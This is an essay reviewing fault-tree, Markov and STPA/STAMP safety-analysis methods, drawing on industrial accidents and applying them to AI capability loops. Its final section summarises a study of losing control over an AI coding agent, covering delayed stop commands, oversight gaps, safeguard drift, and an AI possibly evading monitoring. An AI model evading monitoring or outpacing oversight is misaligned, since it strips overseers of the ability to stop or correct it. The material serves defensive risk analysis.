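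With exclusive-or logic, a subsystem can become more reliable as its parts become less reliable. Suppose a subsystem fails when exactly one of its two parts fails, and each part works with probability p, independently of the other. The subsystem then works with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 if both parts always work, 0.5 if each works half the time, and 1 again if both always fail. Locks (1979), in *Synthesis of Fault Trees*, found a U-shaped curve of this kind for gate G7 and argued that it was a normal result of exclusive-or logic. The curve for the whole cooling system was J-shaped.

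In *Update of Lapp-Powers Fault-Tree Synthesis Algorithm*, Lapp and Powers (1979) replied that their original analysis was correct and that difficulties over the meaning of terms were hard to avoid. In the same journal issue, Lambert's *Comments on the Lapp-Powers "Computer-Aided Synthesis of Fault Trees"* (1979) offered a simpler algorithm for balancing loops.

The choice of gate makes little difference when failures are rare. If two independent faults each have a probability of one in a thousand, using an ordinary OR gate where an exclusive-or gate is correct overstates the result by only one in a million. The choice matters more in AI risk models, where analysts often assign events probabilities near one half. Two independent events at 50% give 75% with an OR gate but 50% with an exclusive-or gate. If one event can cancel the other, the analyst has to represent that explicitly.

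### Where the operators stop

Engineers have applied the method to other systems with some success. Cummings, Lapp and Powers (1983) used it to find the cut sets for a loss of power in an electrical distribution network, and had to evaluate each corrective action explicitly to build the directed graph. Andrews and Morgan (1986), in *Application of the digraph method of fault tree construction to process plant*, used it to produce an accurate tree for a butane vaporiser with several control loops.

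Loops that run at different speeds are harder. Ju, Chen and Chang (2004), in *Constructing Fault Trees for Advanced Process Control Systems*, examine a heat exchanger with two nested controllers. The outer controller measures the temperature of a liquid and sets a target for the flow of steam that heats it. The inner controller, which runs much faster, measures the steam flow and adjusts the valve to meet the target.

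Suppose the steam sensor jams at too high a reading. The inner controller closes the valve, but the reading stays high, so the valve stays almost shut and the liquid cools. The outer controller raises the steam target until it exceeds the false reading. The inner controller then opens the valve fully and the liquid overheats, so the outer controller lowers the target again. The temperature can swing back and forth indefinitely.

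A directed graph shows every causal link in this example but not the difference in speed. Ju and colleagues found that existing operators often produced incorrect trees for such systems. They needed a rough simulation before they could draw the fault tree, so they traced what would happen after each possible fault, using the same scale from −10 to 10, and designed new operators from the results.

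An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Fault-tree structures of override control systems* (2003), addresses a similar problem in a furnace with two controllers and one fuel valve. One controller normally keeps the outgoing liquid at the right temperature. The other takes over if the furnace tubes get too hot. The arrows that matter therefore change while the furnace is running, which the standard graph cannot represent. Here too, existing methods gave incomplete trees, and the researchers used simulation results to build better ones.

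Storage also causes problems. FAULTFINDER checks certain pipe loops for contradictions, such as too much fluid at one end and too little at the other. Hunt had to exempt loops that contain a tank, because a tank can fill or empty, so both readings can be correct. He also cites a review by Andow, which concluded that control loops caused problems for every published algorithm because of the effect of time.

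The operators represent regulation well when engineers know the controller's design and how it fails. They are less promising for the growth of AI, because its feedback loops run at different speeds. A company can release new software in weeks but needs years to build a data centre. The loops also involve storage, because companies accumulate chips and money.

### AltaRica 3.0

The methods described so far require an analyst to break or replace a loop before calculating anything, but an analyst using AltaRica 3.0 can leave the loop in the model. *The AltaRica 3.0 Project for Model-Based Safety Assessment* (Prosvirnova, Batteux and colleagues, 2013) presents this language for describing a system's components, the events that change them and the connections between them. Software then works out the consequences and can generate a fault tree. Engineers used an earlier version of the language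 in certifying the flight controls of the Falcon 7X, a business jet, but loops were difficult to model in that version because it calculated values in a fixed order.

When an event occurs in AltaRica 3.0, the software updates the states of the components, such as whether a valve is open. It then works out the values that pass between them, such as flows, in the following steps:

1. It calculates every value whose inputs it already knows, and repeats this until it can calculate no more.
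2. It gives each remaining value a default that the analyst chose in advance.
3. It checks whether all the equations hold, and reports an error if any do not.

Prosvirnova and colleagues give the example of two valves in series. When a valve is open, the flow on its left equals the flow on its right, whichever way the fluid moves. The software turns this into two equations, each of which sets one flow to the value of the other. The default flow is zero, so fluid moves through the valves only if something elsewhere supplies a flow.

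The AI loop works the same way. If both links hold and nothing outside affects the loop, the software cannot calculate either C or R first, so it sets both to their default values. Two false defaults produce one of the loop's fixed points, and two true defaults produce the other. If one default is true and the other false, the software reports an error. For a thermostat, whose equations have no solution, it reports an error whatever the defaults are. An error report is more useful than a fault tree that hides the contradiction by leaving out a link.

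An analyst needs the same knowledge to set the defaults as to choose between standby and running. AltaRica does add memory, because a component's state stays the same until an event changes it. If the analyst models capability as a state, a company that became capable with the help of a government grant remains capable when the grant ends.

Some of this memory can disappear when the software converts the model into a fault tree, a format that some regulators require. The conversion can lose information if the order of events matters, but it loses nothing if only their combination does. For example, the same events occur whether a grant ends before or after the company has built a profitable system, but the loop keeps running only if the grant ends afterward.

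The model also assumes that no time passes while the values around a loop are calculated. *Towards a Sound Semantics for Dynamic Fault Trees* (Rauzy, 2015) gives a version of the procedure in which the values settle in at most two passes before the model moves to the next event. This suits electricity and fluid in a network, but for a loop that takes a year to complete, the model needs to include when each step happens.

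### Unrolling the AI loop

Unrolling gives each variable a separate copy for each cycle. Let C0 mean that the company has highly capable AI systems now, R1 that it has very large resources in the first cycle, and C1 that it has highly capable systems at the end of that cycle. The equations for three cycles are:

R1 = t1 OR (b1 AND C0)

C1 = s1 OR (a1 AND R1)

R2 = t2 OR (b2 AND C1)

C2 = s2 OR (a2 AND R2)

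R3 = t3 OR (b3 AND C2)

C3 = s3 OR (a3 AND R3)

No variable depends on itself any more, so an analyst can draw an ordinary fault tree with C3 at the top and get a single answer.

Suppose the company has capable systems now and receives no outside push. The loop completes three cycles only if all six links hold. If each link holds independently with probability 0.9, the probability of completing all three cycles is 0.9^6, or about 0.53.

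That figure depends heavily on the six links being independent. If they always held or failed together, the probability would be 0.9. If no two of them ever failed together, it would be 0.4, because six separate 10% chances of failure add up to 60%. One event could break several links, as a recession might by driving away both customers and investors for years. If such shared causes are the main source of dependence, the probability is above 0.53.

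The tree also gets longer with each cycle:

| Cycles | Links | Probability that all links hold | Basic events | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.53 | 13 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.35 | 21 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.12 | 41 | 21 |

The last two columns include C0 and the possible outside pushes s and t in each cycle. Each cut set consists of one starting point and all the links that follow it. A single loop remains manageable because each cycle adds only two cut sets. But if two companies can each build on the other's advances, the number of routes to the top event doubles with every cycle, reaching eight after three cycles and more than a million after twenty.

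The analyst has to estimate the loop's gain before drawing the tree, because the gain determines how many cycles to include, and that number can determine the answer. Suppose that a disaster requires the ten-unit rise in capability from the earlier example, which takes six cycles at a gain of 1.2 and four at a gain of 1.5. If every link has a probability of 0.9, the probability of completing enough cycles is 0.28 for the slower loop and 0.43 for the faster one.

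The links may also become stronger or weaker with each cycle. Suppose that each completed cycle halves each link's chance of failure, because the company gains experience and customers. Each link then holds with a probability of 0.9 in the first cycle, 0.95 in the second and 0.975 in the third, and the probability of completing all three cycles rises to 0.69. If each cycle instead doubles the chance of failure, because further progress gets harder, the link probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the probability of completing all three cycles falls to 0.19.

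An analyst who began with one number now needs three, or six if the two links in each cycle differ. If an outside push can restart the loop after a failure, the strength of a link may also depend on which earlier links failed, and fully describing six links takes 63 numbers. Nuclear engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from records of similar pumps, but there are no records yet for the third cycle of an AI loop that has completed only one.

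A dynamic Bayesian network reduces some of this work. The analyst describes one cycle, using a table that gives the probability of each variable for every combination of its causes. Software then copies the cycle as many times as needed. Variables can have more than two values, such as low, medium and high capability, so the network can represent growth in rough steps.

The analyst can also update the network with new evidence. In the example with constant links, the probability of completing three cycles rises from 0.53 to 0.81 once the company has completed two. Redrawing a short static tree after each cycle would give the same result. Using the same table for every cycle assumes that the links keep their strength. If progress gets harder, the analyst has to add a variable for difficulty and estimate how it changes.

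### Dynamic fault trees and Markov models

Dynamic fault trees represent the order of events without a separate copy of each variable for every date. They supplement AND and OR gates with new ones, several of which Joanne Dugan introduced in 1992. A priority-AND gate is true only if its inputs become true in a certain order. A spare gate switches on a backup when the main component fails.

According to Rauzy, a dynamic fault tree combines three processes. Components change state when events occur, failures pass up the tree, and demands to switch components on or off pass down it. For instance, the failure of a main pump passes up to a gate, which sends a demand down to the spare pump. If the spare then fails, that failure also passes up the tree. A dynamic fault tree can therefore represent the response to a failure, while an ordinary fault tree shows only whether the response worked.

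The new gates also need careful definitions. Rauzy asks what a priority-AND gate should do if its inputs become true at the same moment, or if engineers repair the first component before the second fails. Much of the literature allows only basic events as inputs, which avoids these questions. Rauzy proposes a library with several versions of the gate, so that analysts can pick the one that fits their system.

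Analysts can calculate the probabilities with a Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in and the probability of moving from each to the others. The model can represent loops because a system can leave a state and return to it later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's loop has a 10% chance of starting in any year when it is stopped and a 5% chance of stopping in any year when it is running.

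| Years from now | Chance that the loop is running, if stopped now | Chance that the loop is running, if running now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 5 | 37% | 81% |
| 20 | 64% | 68% |
| Eventually | 67% | 67% |

The analyst can continue this calculation for any number of years without redrawing the model. The starting state matters a lot at first but hardly at all after twenty years. A Boolean equation with two fixed points cannot represent this gradual change.

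A Markov model uses only the present state to predict the next one, so the analyst has to include any relevant history in that state. The number of states grows quickly. Twenty components that can each work or fail have more than a million possible combinations. Rauzy notes that the full graph of states is usually exponentially larger than the model that describes it, so algorithms never build or explore all of it.

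Modeling growth in an AI system's capability requires still more states, one for each level that matters. The analyst has to stop at some highest level, which then covers everything from a system that just reaches it to one a thousand times more capable.

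## The case for analysing control structures instead of event chains

Unrolled trees, dynamic gates and Markov models can represent some loops, but they still describe an accident as events that lead to other events. Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that accidents happen when people and machines do not keep a system's behaviour within safe limits, so an analyst should instead study how that control works and why it might be inadequate.

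Fault trees, event trees and simple sequences of events are all event-chain models. Leveson accepts that they work well for fairly simple systems whose physical parts can break. Her objections concern software, management, and organisations that change over time.

### Where a chain starts

An investigator who works backward from an accident has to stop somewhere, and the event at the stopping point often becomes the "root cause". Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, lists reasons for stopping that have little to do with how the accident happened. The event may be familiar or have a known remedy, the information may run out, or the explanation may suit the organisation because it doesn't embarrass anyone important.

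In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor collapsed and cut the control cables that ran through it. The pilot landed safely, partly because he had trained himself to steer with the engines alone. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, traced the accident back only as far as the baggage handler who had closed the door, although investigators wanted design changes. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

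Investigators also choose how to explain the links between events. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines flight to Cali, Colombia, asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo. One of them then typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson gives seven explanations of how the request led to the wrong entry, ranging from a pilot not checking the new course to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Any one of them is enough to connect the two events, so an investigator who finds one may not look for the others.

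This criticism applies more to accident investigations than to fault trees drawn in advance, since an OR gate can include all seven explanations. But a fault tree also has to stop somewhere. In the example of the bursting tank, the tree ends at "motor relay sticks" and doesn't cover why the company bought that relay or how often anyone inspected it.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson gives another example from a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its settings unchanged. One day a sensor signalled that a gearbox was low on oil, when catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the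 alarm and kept the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

Every component, including the software, did what its specification required, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. Leveson complains that many fault trees cover such cases with a box labelled "Software Fails", which gives engineers no idea what to change.

A defender of fault trees could reply that any narrowness in a tree comes from its author rather than the method. The accident fits under a single AND gate with four inputs: catalyst has just been added, the water flow is still low, a fault signal arrives, and the software freezes its settings. Hunt's tree for the nitric acid cooler also includes a controller that works properly.

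Leveson (2004) concedes much of this in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*. She writes that analysts could display many of the results of her method as a fault tree, and could even use the method to generate one. But she argues that fault tree analysis depends on the analyst's imagination, whereas her method supplies a list of things to look for. The disagreement is therefore about how to search for causes, and only testing the methods on the same system can settle it.

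### One pressure on many defences

In December 1984, water leaked into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The escaping gas killed at least 2,000 people. Described as a chain of events, the accident began when a worker washed some pipes without a safety disk in place to back up the valves. Several defences should have limited the damage, but the refrigeration unit, the vent scrubber, the flare tower, the water sprays and various monitoring instruments were all out of operation at once.

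Leveson argues that this was no coincidence. Demand for the chemical had fallen after 1981, and Union Carbide pressed the plant's managers to reduce losses. The managers halved the maintenance and operating staff, cut the position of the supervisor who should have overseen the pipe washing, and turned off the refrigeration. The chemical was supposed to stay at or below 5°C, with an alarm at 11°C. Without refrigeration it was usually close to 20°C, so the managers also weakened the alarm by raising its threshold to 20°C.

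An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose each of five defences is out of service 10% of the time. If they are independent, all five are out together only 0.001% of the time. Now suppose the plant is under severe cost pressure 10% of the time, and each defence is out of service 80% of the time during those periods and about 2% of the time otherwise. Each is still out 10% of the time overall, but all five are out together about 3% of the time, more than 3,000 times as often.

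An analyst could get this right in a fault tree by placing "managers are cutting costs" beneath all five defences. But that one box would have to represent several years of decisions, some harmless and some not, and the analyst would need to give it a probability. In Leveson's experience, analysts either leave such factors out because they do not know how to estimate them, or make up a number.

### Drift towards the boundary of safe operation

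Cost pressure also tends to push organisations towards unsafe operation. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, whose 1997 account Leveson quotes and adopts, argued that major accidents often follow a gradual migration towards the boundary of safe behaviour. Many people in an organisation try to work faster or more cheaply. Each choice is reasonable given what that person knows, but together the choices use up the margin of safety. Eventually a normal variation in somebody's behaviour triggers an accident. If an extra safeguard had prevented that trigger, another would probably have come along later.

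Rasmussen thought the direction of this drift was predictable and perhaps controllable, because people explore the limits of established practice in search of something more efficient.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Leveson uses Rasmussen's analysis of the accident. The first officer was supposed to stay on the car deck until the doors were closed, but had left early for the wheelhouse, as was common practice, to keep to the schedule. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light for them. The crew had also lowered the bow by filling ballast tanks, because the ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper car deck. The water that came in ran freely across a deck built without dividers so that vehicles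 could load quickly.

Different people had made the decisions about the ship, the port and the timetable, and none of them could see how those decisions would combine. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived safely.

Drift can form a reinforcing loop. A shortcut saves time and no accident follows, so the timetable comes to depend on the shortcut, which leaves less time for the remaining checks. A fault tree drawn when the ferry was new might have included the first officer's check as a safeguard, and the check would have stayed in the tree after officers stopped making it.

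The evidence for drift comes mainly from investigations of disasters. These cases show that a safeguard's condition when it is analysed is a poor guide to its condition several years later. But they cannot be used to estimate how often cost pressure leads to an accident, because nobody investigates companies that cut costs for ten years without one.

### Constraints, controllers and feedback

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its basic unit is the safety constraint, a limit that the system must stay within. For the English reactor, the constraint is that cooling water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow into the reactor. Programmers can follow this constraint by making the software always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

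Controllers enforce the constraints. They can be people, organisations or machines, and they form a hierarchy. In a typical industry, the legislature is at the top, followed by regulators, company managers, operators and automatic controllers, with the physical process at the bottom. Controllers act on the level below them through laws, budgets, procedures and commands, and receive feedback from it through reports, inspections and sensor readings.

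Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out the process's state, and a model of the process. A thermostat's model needs only one or two variables, while a model for air traffic control needs a great many. Human controllers carry the model in their heads.

Accidents often happen when this model stops matching the process. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator showed that a valve had been sent a signal to close. It did not show whether the valve had closed, and the valve was stuck open. A model can also go out of date when the process changes. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from its predecessor, the Ariane 4, but kept part of the Ariane 4's guidance software.

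Delays matter at every level. Sensors take readings at intervals, and equipment takes time to respond. Safety standards can take years to write, and the technology may have changed by then. Leveson notes that organisations often deal with these delays by giving more control to people lower in the hierarchy, who get information sooner.

STAMP still covers broken components, since a failed valve is one of the things a system has to control. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson stresses that her approach extends the older assumptions about accidents rather than discarding them. She accepts that STAMP may not be the answer for the process industry, but insists that the industry must update its tools in some way.

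### STPA applied to an aircraft's brakes

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, turns the model into a procedure. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain it in a handbook, using the example of a control unit that automatically applies an aircraft's wheel brakes after landing. The analysis has four steps:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** Losses include death, injury and damage to the aircraft. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as the aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. This can happen if it slows down too little after landing. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, in this case a minimum rate of deceleration.
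2. **Draw the control structure.** The flight crew can arm the control unit, switch it off or brake by hand. The control unit sends commands to the brakes. It receives readings of wheel speed and of whether there is weight on the wheels.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each control action in turn and asks when it would create a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analyst looks for reasons why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe action might have no effect.

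In the third step, the analyst considers four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example for the automatic brakes |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the action | The unit does not brake after landing |
| The controller gives the action | The unit brakes during a normal take-off |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The unit starts braking too long after touchdown |
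| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The unit stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

The second type also covers braking too weakly, or harder on one side than the other. Each entry must state the circumstances, because braking is safe after landing but dangerous during take-off. Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. That claim covers only the classification, so an analyst who leaves a controller out of the diagram will not examine its actions.

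The fourth step produces explanations such as this one. The wheels slide on a wet runway without spinning properly, so the sensors report a low wheel speed. The control unit's model therefore shows the aircraft as still in the air, and the unit does not brake. Something similar happened to a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and increased engine power, which made the aircraft speed up and hit an embankment.

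Another scenario involves a loop, in which the control unit's own action changes the feedback that determines what it does next. The unit pulses the brakes to prevent a skid, and the measured wheel speed may briefly fall to zero as it does so. If the unit treats a zero reading as a sign that the aircraft has stopped, it will stop braking.

Both scenarios are chains of events, and an analyst could draw either as a branch of a fault tree. This is awkward for a method whose supporters criticise event chains. Leveson and Thomas can answer that STAMP includes chains as a special case, and that their analysts derive the chains from a control-loop diagram. That answer is reasonable, but it means that STPA's main advantage is in how it finds scenarios. The finished braking scenario follows the loop once and stops, as an unrolled fault tree would.

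### The Moerdijk explosion analysed both ways

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Leveson first describes the accident as a sequence of nine events, summarised here. Workers were restarting the plant after replacing the catalyst. They warmed the reactors with a liquid called ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas, raising the pressure. The plant burns off waste gas in a flare. An automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas. Further heating caused more reactions and more gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded, starting a large fire and hitting two people with the pressure wave and burning pellets.

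The safety equipment worked as designed until the reactor itself burst. Leveson then goes through the control structure and asks why each controller acted as it did:

| Controller | Actions and omissions | Beliefs and circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic control system | Did not stop the process when temperature and pressure became unsafe | Engineers had configured it for normal operation, not for start-up |
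| Operators | Added heat and did not respond to alarms | They expected alarms during start-up, thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and had no display of how fast the temperature was rising |
| Designers | Provided too few temperature sensors to detect hot spots | They believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst |
| Managers | Let inexperienced operators write the start-up instructions, without expert review | They relied on operators to notice anything strange and stop the process |
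| Regulators | Checked mainly that the company had the right procedures on paper | They had limited resources and left companies to find their own shortcomings |

The designers' belief had once been correct. Tests had shown that the original catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. The new catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, though no explosions. Leveson asks whether this information reached the people who analysed the hazards at Moerdijk.

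The two accounts lead to different remedies. An engineer working from the list of events might install bigger relief devices or redesign the system that trapped the gas. One working from the control analysis would also add a test whenever the catalyst changes, a display of the rate of heating, and an independent review of start-up instructions. These additions would help prevent accidents that began in other ways too.

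Leveson based her analysis on the Dutch Safety Board's report, so the example does not show that a control analysis would have uncovered facts that other investigators missed. She praises the Board for going well beyond a list of failures. She organises its findings and raises questions that the report left open, such as why the designers had not included an automatic emergency stop.

### Risk without probabilities

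Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, and it does not produce a probability for the accident. An analyst who finds that an aircraft's brakes could engage during take-off records this as unsafe, no matter how unlikely it is or what backups exist.

Leveson replies that the available probabilities are often misleading. In the main example, an Air Force system had a relief valve to prevent excess pressure and a second valve as a backup. An operator commanded the first valve to open, and the panel lights indicated that it had. But the lights only detected that power had reached the valve, which was still shut. The operator therefore did not use the backup, and the system exploded. An extensive risk assessment had correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but it had overlooked the wiring of the lights, which made the failure of one valve enough to cause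 an explosion.

She adds that if the assessors had noticed the wiring, they should have corrected it rather than estimated its probability. Failures of software and management decisions are also hard to assign probabilities to, because they do not occur randomly at rates that engineers can measure. Estimates for physical components can be wrong too. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

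This is a good reason to distrust a low total but a weaker reason to do without comparisons, because some flaws are harder to fix than a misleading light. In the tank example, the fault tree showed that a stuck motor relay was 3,000 times as likely to burst the tank as a joint failure of the pressure switch and the timer. An STPA analyst could find both causes but would have no grounds for addressing the relay first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, but that does not help here because both causes burst the tank.

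Leveson now defines risk by how well a system's controls can enforce its safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. She offers no scale for measuring this. The lack of probabilities matters less for AI scenarios, because analysts have few records from which to estimate them. But a regulator who can afford only one of several safeguards would still need some way to choose between them.

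### What STPA covers in a loop

A control structure is made of loops, so an analyst does not have to break them before starting. Leveson and Thomas point out that the traditional approach of analysing a system's parts separately assumes that the parts are not subject to feedback. Leveson writes that feedback is "difficult or impossible" to include in an event-chain model. Her claim is too strong for balancing loops in well-understood equipment, as the fault trees for the nitric acid cooler show. It is a fairer criticism of fault trees for organisations, whose control loops nobody has fully specified.

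For each loop, an STPA analyst asks whether the controller receives feedback, whether that feedback is timely and accurate, and whether the controller interprets it correctly. The analyst then asks the corresponding questions about the commands the controller sends. These questions can reveal that a loop is missing, broken or too slow.

Control structures do not show how strong a loop is. Leveson and Thomas state that a control structure cannot be run as a simulation. In their braking example, the unit must begin to brake within "TBD" (to be determined) seconds of touchdown. Engineers have to calculate that figure separately, using the aircraft's speed, its weight and the length of the runway. Likewise, in her account of Moerdijk, Leveson identifies the missing display of the heating rate but does not calculate how quickly the reaction grew or how long the operators had to stop it.

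For the AI loop, the missing figure depends on gain and delay. In the earlier example, a ten-unit rise in capability took six trips around the loop at a gain of 1.2 and four at a gain of 1.5. If each trip takes three months, a regulator that needs 15 months to restrict the company's computing power would act in time in the first case but too late in the second. Both cases have the same control structure, and the analyst would record the same unsafe control action for each, "regulator restricts computing power too late".

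The reinforcing loop also has no obvious place in the analysis, because revenue that pays for more chips is neither a command nor feedback to a controller. Leveson and Thomas allow arrows for other inputs and outputs, so an analyst applying STPA to AI companies can include money and computing power in the diagram. But the four types of unsafe control action apply only to commands. The analyst could find that a manager's decision to spend the revenue on chips was unsafe without learning whether the resulting growth would fade or accelerate.

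Leveson recognises this limit. She describes the control structure as a static model. To study how controls weaken over time, she adds a simulation of the feedback loops responsible.

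## Control-structure analyses of frontier AI development

Several groups have applied STPA and related methods to AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a company that lets an AI coding agent work on its own software. A coding agent writes, runs and edits programs, sometimes for a day at a time.

They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop AI's changes to the company's software and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a company can lose control even if its staff could eventually undo every change.

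The company is a generic one that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from the safety frameworks and technical reports of leading AI developers and from Californian and European law. They assumed it already had safeguards, such as monitoring, human review of code and limits on the agent's access, and looked for what could still go wrong.

### Why they set fault trees aside

Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams but decided against all three. Like Leveson, they object that these methods miss accidents in which every part works. Hunt's tree for the nitric acid cooler showed that this objection is too sweeping. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the methods assume a clear triggering event, and there may not be one if a company loses control gradually.

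Carlucci and colleagues also decided against estimating probabilities. Analysts have done this for cyberattacks that use AI, because they have decades of records and a standard way to break an attack into steps. For loss of control, they have no such breakdown, and no catastrophic case has occurred. The researchers therefore did not rank the hazards they found, and left that to people with access to a company's internal records.

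### Gaps in the published rules

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for examining a system known only from a general description. The analyst reads how the system is supposed to operate and checks that every control loop has a controller, an action and feedback. AI companies do not publish a single description of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public sources. Where the sources did not mention a controller or any feedback, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing.

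The resulting control structure has 21 rows, one for each control action, and the analysis found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents contain plenty of detail about monitoring and access limits, but much less about who sets the rules behind them. Four of the actions have no named controller:

- maintaining the policy on what the AI may access
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
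- pausing or restricting a model that is already in use
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders ought to be able to find out who is responsible for them.

Authority to expand the use of AI is also clearer than authority to reduce it. A senior safety officer may approve the temporary use of a new model inside the company before its audit is complete, but no document names anyone who can withdraw that approval. The same table gives this officer general authority over how widely the company deploys its models, which narrows the gap. However, the company still lacks a controller who would pause or restrict a model already in use if confidence in it fell, so it has no balancing loop that reduces a model's use in response to bad news about it.

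These are gaps in public documents, and a company may have filled them internally. Carlucci and colleagues treat each gap that outsiders cannot check as something the company should disclose.

### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the company to three controllers: a safety and security team, the software engineers and the AI agent. The engineers and the safety team control the agent, which controls the company's codebase.

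In one unsafe control action, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful code. Staff may have recognised the problem but needed approval to act, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue. Other automated systems may also have picked up the code already, so stopping the agent no longer helps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent works for eight hours and a person reviews its activity half an hour later. A harmful change from the first ten minutes would go unnoticed for more than eight hours, even if the monitoring and the stop command worked perfectly. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that oversight must detect and respond to problems faster than the AI can take any action that affects safety. They do not calculate how fast that is, which would require measurements from a real company.

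They used a language model to generate about 250 accident scenarios and another copy of the model to sort these into general types. They verified the scenarios but warn that using the model may have skewed which ones they considered.

The choice of controllers also affects the results. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. Their own STECA model of the company, for example, has 15 controllers, while their STPA model has three because they kept it small to make it manageable. They regard such differences as normal for qualitative methods, which record the analyst's judgements so that others can check them.

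### Safeguards that weaken without breaking

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, starts from the fact that ordinary work varies. A developer may write careful instructions one day and hasty ones the next. The analyst divides the work into functions, traces how each affects the others, and asks what would happen if several were performed at the same time with less care than usual, though still within the normal range.

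Carlucci and colleagues found four ways in which this could weaken a company's safeguards:

- **Safeguards drift together.** Busy staff grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Safeguards that should back one another up all weaken at once, as the defences at Bhopal did under cost pressure.
- **The model changes overnight.** The company switches to a new AI model, but its monitoring still suits the old one.
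- **Explanations influence reviewers.** The agent submits an explanation with its code. Reviewers who read it may check only that the code matches the explanation, instead of judging the code independently.
- **The agent's code becomes the norm.** Reviewers, and the agent itself, increasingly judge new code against code that the agent wrote earlier.

They discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem.

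The remaining four are hypotheses. Hollnagel designed FRAM for observing how people actually work, whereas Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. They recommend that companies check whether safeguards are drifting by regularly reporting figures such as reviewers' workload, the delay between a warning and a response, and the number and age of exceptions. Companies could publish summaries and give an auditor the details.

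FRAM also assumes that people and machines are trying to do their jobs, so it does not cover an AI that deliberately evades monitoring, which is one of the main worries about loss of control. A company could experience all four patterns even with a well-intentioned AI.

### The loop in the codebase

The agent's influence on the norm is a reinforcing loop. The agent writes code, a developer submits it, and reviewers accept it into the codebase, which the agent then uses as a guide for its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation also come to reflect the agent's habits. If it tends to make a particular mistake, that mistake can end up in the tests meant to catch it.

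An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without anyone noticing. Suppose 2% of the programs in a codebase lack a certain security check. The agent imitates the code it reads, but leaves out the check 1.3 times as often as that code does. Reviewers object only if new code leaves it out more than 1.5 times as often as the existing code. Each month, the agent's work replaces a tenth of the codebase.

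| Time | Programs without the check | New code without the check | Do reviewers object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 2.6% | No |
| 1 year | 2.9% | 3.7% | No |
| 3 years | 5.8% | 7.5% | No |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 15.3% | No |

The share of programs without the check rises almost sixfold in five years, but the reviewers never object, because their standard changes with the codebase. If they instead rejected any month's code in which more than 5% of programs lacked the check, they would object after about two years. The STPA analysis leads to a similar remedy, which is to require the company to set its safety tests and criteria independently of the AI under evaluation.

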